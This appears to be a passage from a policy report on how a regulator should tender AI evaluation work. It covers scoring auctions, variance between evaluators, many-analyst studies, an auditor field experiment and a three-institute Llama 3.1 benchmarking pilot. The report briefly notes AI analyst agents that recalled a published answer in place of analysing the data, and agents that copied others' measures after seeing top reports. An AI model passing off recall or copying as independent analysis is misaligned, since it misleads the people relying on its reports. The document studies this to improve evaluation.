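DSIT judged the bids for its £5 million research contract on quality as well as price. Yeon-Koo Che's 1993 article *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* is the classic analysis of such contests. In Che's model, bidders offer a price and a level of quality, and the buyer announces a rule that awards points for quality, each worth a set amount of money. Each bidder raises its quality until a further improvement would cost more than the extra points are worth, then competes on price. Che found that a buyer who can commit to the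 rule should reward quality slightly less than its true worth, because this cuts the profits of the most efficient bidders. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) extended the analysis to suppliers who differ in several ways at once, and showed that scoring auctions beat several common alternatives, including price-only auctions with a minimum quality.

The result assumes that the buyer can hold the winner to the promised quality. In a later article, Asker and Cantillon (2010) describe a range of purchases, from pencils, where only price matters, to large defence systems, where a contract can specify some qualities but not others. AI evaluations are closer to defence systems. A bidder can promise "state-of-the-art elicitation" without having to deliver it if nobody can check. Every bidder will then promise it, and price and whatever else the buyer can verify, such as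 staff qualifications or the number of tasks, will decide the contest. If each extra task is worth €1,000 under the rule and a shallow one costs €300 to write, the buyer can expect many shallow tasks.

Scoring has another weakness when the buyer needs several contractors. A rule that scores each bid separately can't reward comparability, because comparability is a property of two evaluations taken together. Three winning bidders could each have an excellent method and still produce results that can't be compared. The buyer could give points for agreeing to run a shared test, but it would have to design that test before seeing the bids.

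### Why two results differ

Researchers who study exam marking have worked on a similar problem for decades, since a student's grade depends partly on who marks the paper. Their main tool is generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from raters, tasks and occasions, and then projects how reliable other designs would be (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) uses a similar equation for language models, treating observed behaviour as the sum of a trait, an effect of the test method and random error. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, does much the same for laboratories.

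For AI evaluations, it helps to split the method's effect in two:

result = true value of model *i* + evaluator effect *j* + interaction *ij* + random error

The evaluator effect raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. A contractor with easier tasks and a larger token budget than its competitor might score all models ten points higher. The interaction is the part of a score that depends on the pairing of evaluator and model, as when a contractor's harness suits one developer's models better than another's. Random error is the variation between repeated runs of the same test.

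Suppose evaluator A tests model 1 and evaluator B tests model 2, each with *n* runs, and the regulator subtracts one average score from the other. It gets the difference in true values, which it wants, plus three unwanted differences: between the evaluator effects, between the interactions and between the average random errors. Subtracting one independent quantity from another adds their variances, so each term counts twice. Averaging over *n* runs divides the variance of the random error by *n*. Writing σ² for a variance, the variance of the difference is

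2(σ²_evaluator + σ²_interaction + σ²_error/n)

Now suppose that the same *J* evaluators each test both models. Evaluator A's effect is present in both of A's scores and disappears when the regulator subtracts them. The interactions and random errors remain, and averaging over *J* independent evaluators divides their variance by *J*:

2(σ²_interaction + σ²_error/n)/J

This works even if the evaluators use different methods. A strict contractor and a lenient one can both take part, provided each applies its own method to both models and reports on a scale that allows subtraction. They also have to measure the same construct. Otherwise there is no single true value to estimate, and the differences between constructs end up in the evaluator effects and interactions.

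### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical cyber test scored from 0 to 100, model 1 is truly ten points better than model 2. The standard deviation is 8 points for the evaluator effect, 4 for the interaction and 15 for a single run, and each evaluator makes 25 runs per model. The variances are therefore 64 for the evaluator, 16 for the interaction and 225/25 = 9 for the averaged random error. If all the errors are normally distributed, the designs compare as follows.

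| Design | Variance of the difference | 95 percent margin | Chance that the worse model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different evaluator for each model | 178 | ±26 points | 23% |
| A different evaluator for each, linked by a reference model | 100 | ±20 points | 16% |
| One evaluator for both models | 50 | ±14 points | 8% |
| The same three evaluators for both models | 17 | ±8 points | under 1% |

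With a different evaluator for each model, the regulator would pick the wrong model nearly a quarter of the time. Extra runs reduce only the random error, so increasing each contractor's runs from 25 to 2,500 would shrink the margin only from 26 points to 25. If a tighter tender with common scoring rules and token budgets halved the standard deviation of the evaluator effect, the margin would fall to 18 points.

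The reference model in the table serves as a bridging test. The regulator subtracts each contractor's score for the reference model from that contractor's score for the new model. This removes the evaluator effects, but the calculation now contains four interactions and four random errors instead of two of each, for a variance of 4(σ²_interaction + σ²_error/n). A bridging test with one reference model therefore helps only if the evaluator variance is larger than the sum of the other two terms, as it is here (64 against 25). Where contractors already work in much the same way, the bridging test could make the comparison worse. Using several reference models reduces the added noise, and three would lower the variance in this example to 67.

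### What real data suggest about the terms

To estimate the values in the equation for AI contractors, several contractors would have to test several models. Studies of parts of an evaluation give some idea of what to expect.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the terms for LLM judges (language models that mark other models' answers) from 350,000 judgments by up to nine judges. The main question sets covered 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups). On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, a single current-generation judge could not reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 however many questions it marked, because extra questions average out a judge's random errors but not its tendency to favour certain systems. A panel of five judges reached the threshold with 30 questions, each marked three times. Adding a weak judge, an outdated one and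 a duplicate to the panel reduced the number of questions needed to 25.

The scoring instructions mattered more than the number of judges. Anand first gave the judges a generic scale from 0 to 5, then MT-Bench's own template, a scale from 1 to 10 and some reference answers. On matched material, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, their preferences for particular systems almost vanished and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a contractor that always put the new model first would inflate its win rate. These results suggest that a well-chosen scoring procedure may improve a tender more than an additional contractor would.

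A judge only marks answers, but a contractor also chooses tasks, builds a harness and does the elicitation, so contractors probably differ from each other more than judges do. The differences between systems that a buyer cares about may also be small. When Anand kept only the ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of questions.

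In the same study, 99.8 percent of Anand's repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which made the random error look like zero. When contractors are asked to prove repeatability, one that reports perfect agreement between runs may therefore have read the same run several times.

Results also depend on which test a contractor chooses. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models alike. Tests of safety concepts such as refusal and bias often did not. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two contractors measuring "refusal" could therefore reach different results because one used multiple-choice questions and the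 other free text. Desai and colleagues add that safety concepts may have several distinct aspects, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that either test is bad.

Naming the benchmark in the tender would not fully solve this. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of an earlier project, HELM, on the models and benchmarks both had covered. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others that scored free-text answers by exact match, probably because HELM had first shown the models worked examples. Only three models overlapped, so these figures are rough, but they show how a detail of the prompt can change a ranking on the same benchmark.

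### When varied methods help

Varied methods are most useful when several evaluators test one system. The average of *J* independent results has a variance of (σ²_evaluator + σ²_interaction + σ²_error/n)/J. In the invented example, the standard deviation around the true value is 9.4 points for one evaluator's result and 5.4 points for the average of three.

The benefit of using several evaluators depends on how independent their errors are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors carries only as much information as a smaller group of independent ones. If every pair of evaluators has errors with correlation ρ, then *J* evaluators are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three evaluators are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more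 never raises that number above two. Contractors that use the same harness, copy the same public tasks or share staff could easily have correlated errors. Anand found something similar among open-weight judges, which disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them.

An average can also mislead when most errors are in the same direction. Suppose three contractors test one model with different elicitation methods and report success rates of 5, 10 and 30 percent. The average is 15 percent, but if the highest result is genuine, the model can succeed 30 percent of the time and the other two contractors' methods failed to show it. When a risk threshold is at stake, the regulator should have someone repeat the highest result, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. If the result holds up, the regulator can give the average little weight.

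### When varied methods harm

Letting evaluators choose their own methods is most harmful when each one tests a different system, because the effects of system and method are then confounded. If contractor A gives model 1 a score of 60 and contractor B gives model 2 a score of 45, model 1 may be 15 points better, or contractor A may have scored 15 points more generously, and no one can determine which from the two scores alone.

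A buyer can easily create this problem by accident. If it divides a year's new models among three contractors to save time, no model is tested by more than one contractor. The same happens when a new contractor replaces an old one and tests only new models.

### The case against one fixed method

With one prescribed method, evaluators can no longer differ much, which takes care of most of the confounding. But the buyer also loses the chance to average out the method's own faults. Part of the interaction comes from how well a method suits a particular model, and everyone who uses that method shares it. If σ²_method is the variance of this shared part, and σ²_interaction now covers only what remains specific to each evaluator, the variance of the difference between two models becomes

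2(σ²_method + (σ²_interaction + σ²_error/n)/J)

Adding evaluators who share a method does not reduce the first term. Suppose that 12 of the 16 units of interaction variance in the invented example come from the method. Three evaluators who share it would have a margin of ±11 points, against ±8 if each used an independent method and tested both models. Even an unlimited number of evaluators sharing the method would only reduce the margin to about ±10. If the method also shifts every model's score by the same amount, that error cancels when the regulator compares models but remains when it compares one model with a fixed threshold.

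BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how such an error can go unnoticed. It asks, for example, who is strong when a passage says only that Maria and John go to the gym, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. If a tender prescribed this measure, contractors might all report that smarter models were less biased, even if those models only reasoned better.

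Fixed tests also age. Four of the 56 benchmarks were already saturated when Desai and colleagues ran them.

Developers can speed up this ageing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about teachers applies to developers too, since a developer that knows which test the regulator uses has reason to work on that test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who went further in 1989 and gave students the answers. Even without cheating, a developer can train on similar tasks and raise its score by more than its model has improved. The equation treats errors as equally likely to help or hurt a model, but tuning always moves the score in the developer's favour. A second contractor using the same test would confirm the inflated result.

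### A common core beside free work

These objections apply more strongly to a tender that fixes the whole evaluation than to one that fixes part of it. A regulator can require all contractors to run a common core, with the same tasks, scoring rules and settings, and let them spend the rest of the budget on methods they choose. If the contractors run the core on at least one model in common, the regulator can estimate how generous each contractor is. The methods they choose can reveal abilities that the core misses, and they give a developer no known target to train for.

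The economic theories broadly support this division into a core and a free part. The core is simple and predictable, so a buyer can describe it in detail and buy it at a fixed price. The free part is complex and likely to change, and Bajari and Tadelis favour flexible contracts for such work.

But a contractor that does both parts has reason to polish the core and neglect the free work, because the buyer can check the core by rerunning it and can't easily check the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the two parts to different firms. That would protect the free work but break the statistical link between the parts, because the buyer would learn nothing about the firm doing the free work from a core that another firm ran. A compromise is to keep the core small and have every firm run it, with no bonus attached to the result.

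The core also corrects only for differences it can detect. A contractor that scores models five points too high on short hacking tasks might score them fifteen points too low on a long simulated attack, because results on the longer test depend far more on the harness. Subtracting five points from the long test's scores would then increase the error. The correction is safer when the free work resembles the core, but such work is less likely to find anything the core missed.

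## Controlled experiments on giving many teams the same question

Researchers in several fields have run experiments that resemble a question-based tender. The organisers give many teams the same data and the same question, let each team choose its own method, and compare the answers. Because everyone has the same data, the answers can differ only because of the teams' choices and mistakes. These "many-analyst" studies measure how much competent teams' answers differ when no method is prescribed, although they didn't involve AI evaluators.

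### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams worked from the career records of 2,053 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish men's divisions. They reported odds ratios, where 1 means equal odds. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest.

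The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If a regulator had hired three of these teams at random, there would have been a two-in-three chance that they disagreed on whether the effect was significant. That overstates how much their estimates differed. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but one had a wider margin of error, so its result was not significant. The middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39, which is close enough for many purposes.

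The stated margins of error are more worrying for a buyer. One team reported an odds ratio of 1.03 with a 95 percent interval from 1.01 to 1.05, and another reported 1.71 with an interval from 1.70 to 1.72. Each interval reflected only chance variation under the team's own method, not how much the result might change under a different one. A regulator that read only one of these reports would have thought the answer was precise.

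The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables (factors, such as a player's position, that analysts hold constant) and many kinds of statistical model. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the differences between their results. Ten teams had controlled for a player's club or league, although the data recorded these at only one point in the player's career. After a debate, the organisers asked those teams to rerun their analyses without these controls and let them decide which version to keep.

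In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. Each team had to say whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams used the same procedure. They largely agreed on four hypotheses, but on each of the other five, between 21 and 37 percent of teams said yes. Teams often produced similar maps of brain activity but reached different verdicts because they drew the regions differently and set different thresholds for significance. A buyer that had collected only the verdicts would not have seen that the maps were similar.

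Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) found greater disagreement in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, when they asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, a sixth showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect. The organisers recorded every analytic decision they could identify, yet these decisions explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the estimates. A buyer could not have removed much of that variation by specifying the two or three most important choices.

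### When method matters more than chance

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same 720 million trading records for a European stock-index future and asked them to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed between 2002 and 2018. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Menkveld and colleagues call the variation that comes from analysts' choices the "nonstandard error" and measure it by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates.

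One hypothesis concerned market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow an unpredictable path. The median team found that efficiency had fallen by 1.1 percent a year, while one team reported a rise of 74,491 percent a year. The interquartile range of the teams' estimates was 6.7 percentage points. It would have been about 3.4 points if the estimates had varied only by the typical standard error.

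Much of the variation came from decisions that a non-specialist would hardly notice. Teams that judged efficiency by comparing price movements over seconds with movements over minutes tended to find a decline, while some of those that compared days with months found an improvement. Estimates varied less for questions that required fewer decisions, such as how clients' share of trading had changed, since the data marked which trades were for clients. Measuring "dangerous cyber capability" requires many decisions, as measuring market efficiency does, so a regulator should expect more disagreement about it than about the percentage of a fixed task set that a model solves.

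Most teams also underestimated how much their results would differ. A contractor may therefore sincerely but wrongly assure the buyer that any competent evaluator would have got the same answer.

### One task with three sets of instructions

A better-written tender might remove some of this variation. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested something similar by having the same researchers do one task three times, with less freedom each time. The researchers used a large annual government survey to estimate by how many percentage points Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed an eligible Mexican-born person's chance of working full-time (at least 35 hours a week). DACA, a US programme that began in 2012, let some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children work legally.

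For Task 1, teams received the question, the eligibility rules and the source of the data, and decided the rest themselves. For Task 2, they had to compare the change in employment among eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with the change among people aged 31 to 35 who were ineligible only because of their age. Task 3 kept this design but supplied a cleaned dataset that marked each person's group. The organisers analysed 145 of the 146 teams that finished, excluding one that had misunderstood the task.

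| | Task 1: free choice | Task 2: prescribed design | Task 3: prescribed design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Interquartile range | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Interquartile range, weighted by precision | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Lowest and highest estimate | −5 and 66 | −39 and 85 | −81 and 65 |
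| Interquartile range of sample size (people) | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
| Teams with a significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Under the written design, the teams' samples became much more alike, but their estimates did not. The estimates drew closer together only when the organisers also supplied the cleaned data, and the evidence for that is weak. None of the changes in the spread of estimates passed the organisers' pre-planned statistical tests, although they had recruited well over the 90 researchers they thought they needed.

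The standard deviation of the estimates never fell, because a few teams kept giving extreme answers. When all the teams worked from the same cleaned file, one estimated that DACA had reduced full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another estimated an increase of 65 points. Someone with 145 reports can take the median to limit the effect of extreme estimates, but a regulator with one contractor cannot.

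The median estimate also rose, from 3.2 points in Task 2 to 5.0 points in Task 3, although the question and the design stayed the same. Preparing the data was evidently a large part of the method, even though readers of a research paper rarely see it.

### Did the teams follow the design?

Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute the wide spread in Task 2 to teams that didn't follow the instructions exactly. The sample sizes support this explanation. A team that applied the Task 2 rules correctly should have had a sample of about 17,382 people, the number in the Task 3 file, but the middle half of the samples ranged from 18,981 to 48,125.

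The organisers also read the teams' code. Between 74 and 81 percent of teams followed each of six eligibility rules as written, but only 47 of the 145 teams matched the whole definition (the paper's text puts the share lower, at 20 to 25 percent). Many of the errors were small. Twenty-one teams included people who had migrated at 16, although the rule said before their 16th birthday. Four selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread a numerical code in the survey's documentation.

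The estimates in Task 2 fell into two clusters. Teams that had matched the definition exactly tended to report larger effects, close to what most teams later found with the cleaned data. The other teams' estimates mostly stayed near the Task 1 results. We would expect this pattern if imperfect compliance caused the spread.

But the organisers looked for this explanation only after they had seen the two clusters, and teams that follow instructions exactly may differ from other teams in other ways. The widening from 3.7 to 4.3 points is also small enough to be chance. The prescribed groups were much smaller than the samples most teams had chosen, and the median standard error doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 points, so the estimates were noisier. Task 1 also left out one eligibility rule by mistake, which makes the first two tasks harder to compare. Most teams clearly did not follow the written design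 exactly, and this probably kept the estimates apart, though that is less certain.

Ambiguity also affected the reporting. In Task 3 the organisers asked how many people were in the treated group, which the file already marked. The middle half of the answers still ran from 5,149 to 11,382, because some teams counted people surveyed before DACA began and others didn't. A regulator's reporting template could be ambiguous in the same way, since "tokens used" could mean tokens per attempt or per task, with or without the text the model reads.

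A team's estimate in one task was a poor predictor of its estimate in another. The correlation was 0.20 between Tasks 1 and 2, 0.08 between Tasks 2 and 3, and 0.02 between Tasks 1 and 3, so few teams were consistently high or low. This matters if a buyer wants to use a common core to learn how generous each contractor is. An AI contractor that runs everything through one harness may be more consistent than an economist starting a fresh analysis, but the buyer would need to check this before using the error in one result to adjust another.

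### AI agents as the analysts

Many-analyst studies with human researchers take a lot of labor. Menkveld and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 27 years of working time. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design with 150 AI agents running on two Claude models, which cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

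The agents disagreed too. When asked how trading volume had changed, those that measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6.1 percent a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. The choice of measure explained 95 percent of the variation. The interquartile range was 10.7 points across all agents, but at most 0.25 among agents that had made the same choice. A buyer could have removed nearly all the disagreement by adding "in dollars" to the question. On market efficiency, though, no single choice explained more than 17 percent of the variation, and agents that used the same measure still differed about as much as the whole group.

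Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the red-card data. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, but the agents still reached conflicting conclusions. Estimates of the effect of television news on how closely people's policy views match their ideology ranged from negative to positive, even among those that passed an AI auditor's checks.

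Agents may disagree less than people for bad reasons. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none tried the approach that 58 percent of the human teams used, although the wording of the instructions may have influenced this. All the agents on one Claude model chose the same type of efficiency measure, and 87 percent of those on the other chose a different type. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a panel of nine model judges that was equivalent to only about two independent votes because the judges shared errors. The same problem could arise if several contractors used the same model to automate their work.

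Agents may also recall a published answer instead of analysing the data, as some of Bertran and colleagues' agents did with the red-card result in early runs. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which used agents to re-examine published finance papers, had no test to distinguish recall from independent analysis.

### What feedback does to the spread

In the red-card study, teams reviewed descriptions of each other's methods with the results removed. Each team received comments from about five others on average and could then change its approach. After this round and the later debate, the teams' estimates still ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

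Menkveld and colleagues had teams revise their estimates in three steps. Teams first received comments from two reviewers, then saw the five best-rated papers, and finally could submit any estimate they liked without code to support it. No single step significantly reduced the interquartile range of the estimates, but together they cut it by 47 percent. Because every team went through every step, the study can't show how much the estimates would have converged if teams had simply tried again.

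Huntington-Klein and Portner did have a comparison group. After each task, they randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to review each other's work in pairs. Reviewed pairs became more alike after the first task, but unreviewed pairs converged more after the second, and overall the reviews had no consistent effect. But revision was optional, and fewer than 30 researchers revised their work after any task. Reviews might work better if contractors had to answer the comments before being paid.

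Gao and Xiao's experiment with AI agents gives a reason to distrust convergence when it does happen. Written reviews from other agents led 42 percent of the agents to change their measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, estimates clustered tightly around some measures, mainly because agents copied. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Human experts presumably copy less blindly, but the last step of Menkveld and colleagues' study explicitly allowed teams to adopt another team's result. A regulator that wants independent answers should therefore let contractors compare methods before any of them has seen the others' results.

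### Vague questions, unusual teams and low stakes

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that the red-card teams' results differed mainly because the organisers' question was unclear. Some teams tried to describe how often players of different skin tones received red cards, while others tried to isolate the effect of skin tone itself. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with one precise question, the results varied little.

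Huntington-Klein and Portner designed Task 2 partly to test this objection, and a more precise question did not bring their teams' results closer together. Bertran and colleagues' agents also disagreed when the target quantity was fixed. The trading-volume result, however, fits the objection. Clarifying the question seems to work well when one ambiguous word causes most of the disagreement, and less well when the disagreement comes from dozens of small decisions. The objection makes the red-card study more relevant to someone writing a tender, since "does this model materially help a novice?" is at least as vague as the question about referees.

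The teams were also volunteers. Most of the researchers in the DACA study joined through social media, and nearly half of those eligible dropped out before finishing the first task. A regulator would screen its contractors, which might reduce the spread of results. Still, 87 percent of those who finished had doctorates, and two separate analyses by the organisers found no strong link between the researchers' backgrounds and their results. In the finance study, about a third of the teams included someone who had published in a leading journal, and teams that rated higher on such measures did not agree more closely with one another.

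The quality of the work may be a better guide than the reputation of the team. Menkveld and colleagues found that the interquartile range was a third smaller for papers that reviewers rated one standard deviation higher. Yet *Non-standard errors* (2021), an earlier version of the same study, reported only a weak relationship. The organisers later switched to statistical methods that are less sensitive to extreme answers, so the finding depended on the choice of method.

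Finally, the participants had little at stake. Researchers in the DACA study received $2,000 and authorship for finishing, regardless of the quality of their work, and the finance teams were also guaranteed co-authorship. That gave them less reason to check for errors or to bend the results. A contractor that hopes for more business from an AI developer has more reason to do both.

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents different instructions for testing the same hypothesis. Some received a sceptical description of it, while others were told to look for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The study's AI auditor rejected far more of the work from agents told to look for support, but the analyses that passed still tended to favour the result the instructions encouraged.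 Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. A prompt is only a rough substitute for a commercial interest, but the result suggests that checking each report for sound methods won't remove a bias in what contractors choose to report.

### Auditors with something to lose

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor that reported a violation risked losing the client. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, picked at random.

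For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about violations.

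The false readings were consistent, with many just below the legal limit. A buyer that judged quality by how closely auditors agreed would have rated them highly. Because the errors all favoured the paying client, hiring more auditors on the same terms would only have added false readings.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI regulator that adopted only one of them shouldn't expect the full effect.

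### From analysts to AI evaluators

The many-analyst teams all had to use the data they were given, but an AI contractor under an open tender also chooses the tasks and the harness that produce its data. The spread between contractors' results could therefore be larger than in any of these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, a summary of the red-card study, raises the question of what would have happened if the teams could also have chosen which referee decisions to examine.

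However, some features of AI evaluation should reduce disagreement between teams. Economists have to infer the effect of a policy from messy surveys, whereas an evaluator can often count the tasks a model completes, and can run the test again. A regulator can also supply the test as working software, which is closer to Task 3 than to Task 2. The contractor then has no eligibility rules to misread, although it can still change a setting or use an old version.

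The Gujarat results carry over more directly, because AI developers also choose and pay many of their evaluators, and they benefit from a result just under a risk threshold as a factory benefits from a reading just under a pollution limit. Re-checking may be easier for AI models than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest checker can get different readings. A regulator that keeps access to the exact version of the model can repeat the contractor's test months later, and any difference beyond normal run-to-run variation would need an explanation.

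## What happens when different evaluators test the same AI model

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore each ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The benchmarks were probably already too easy for the model, but the institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama. Although the model is now old, the pilot is still the most direct evidence on whether competent evaluators get the same answer, because the institutes compared their code to find out why their answers differed.

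### One maths test, three scores

GSM8K is a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples. The US institute reported that the model answered 96.4 percent of the questions correctly, the UK institute 94.8 percent and the Singapore institute 89.9 percent.

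The teams had kept notes on their settings and met every week. To explain the gap, they shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced it to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. For example, a program that checks for "1200" may mark "$1,200" wrong, and a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a calculation never gives an answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

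Llama's apparent error rate on GSM8K fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent although the model was the same, so well over half of the errors in the first result came from the test rather than the model. If Singapore used all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, about 83 answers changed from wrong to right.

A tender could have named the model, the benchmark, the number of examples and the style of prompt, and still allowed all of this. The US and Singapore institutes matched on all four, yet their first results were the furthest apart. After the fix, their results differed by only 0.2 points, while the UK's, which used different examples, was at least 1.4 points below both. The choice of examples may explain the remaining gap, but the pilot didn't test this.

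### How far apart two evaluators could be

The three scores give a rough estimate of how much evaluators differ. If evaluators' results scatter around an average with standard deviation *s*, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. About 95 percent of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.8*s*. Laboratories use the same threshold, which ISO 5725 calls the reproducibility limit. The pilot also included SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for which the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts.

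| | GSM8K, first results | GSM8K, after the fix | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation between institutes | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Gap that two evaluators could show on the same model | about 9 | about 2 | about 13 |
| Margins reported by the UK and US | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.3 |

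Before the fix, one evaluator could have scored Llama nine points higher than another on GSM8K without either noticing anything wrong. If a buyer had hired one of them to test Llama and the other to test a rival model, a nine-point lead might have come only from the evaluators' different methods.

The margins that the UK and US institutes reported did not reflect this disagreement. The institutes didn't define these margins, but on GSM8K they equal one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, so they seem to describe how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. All three institutes used the same questions, so question sampling can't explain why they disagreed. The standard deviation between the institutes' scores was about six times the typical reported margin on GSM8K before the fix, and about 13 times on SQuAD 2.0. In the many-analyst studies, too, each team's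 margin covered chance but not its choice of method.

Three evaluators are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If evaluators' results follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the GSM8K standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 21 points before the fix and from 0.5 to 5.5 after it. For SQuAD 2.0, it runs from 2.5 to 30. Singapore's uncorrected score accounts for most of the GSM8K standard deviation before the fix, since the UK and US scores were only 1.6 points apart. The evidence that the fix worked is that the shared code revealed the cause, not that the standard deviation fell.

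The pilot also tested only one AI model, and the variance model described earlier needs at least two to separate an evaluator's general strictness from its effect on a particular model. A parser that rejects dollar signs, for example, lowers the scores only of models that write them. Nobody can tell from the pilot whether Singapore's set-up would have lowered every model's score by six points or only Llama's.

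The first two standard deviations also come from an easy test. When a model gets nearly everything right, good evaluators' scores can't differ by much. Their results have many more chances to diverge when they test an agent that attacks a simulated network for hours.

### The reading test

SQuAD 2.0 is a set of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The institutes used it to test whether the model would make up realistic but incorrect answers. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer.

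The UK gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore also gave basic instructions but added four examples, and its score was 4.2 points higher than the UK's. The US gave no examples but asked the model to reason step by step. It also wrote prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. Because the US changed several things at once, the pilot can't show how much each change contributed.

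The difference between the US and UK results was not caused by a bug. A buyer that wants to know how well Llama can handle unanswerable questions should prefer the US result, since a weak prompt hides ability. A buyer that wants to know how often Llama invents answers for ordinary users may prefer the UK result, since few users spend days refining a prompt. A request to "test the model for hallucination" could mean either, and under a question-based specification each contractor would decide which one the buyer meant.

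The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores across different levels of prompt optimisation, which is more informative than a single number. But a regulator with a threshold of 80 would still have to decide whether a model that scores between 73 and 83 has passed.

### Shared work is not a repeat test

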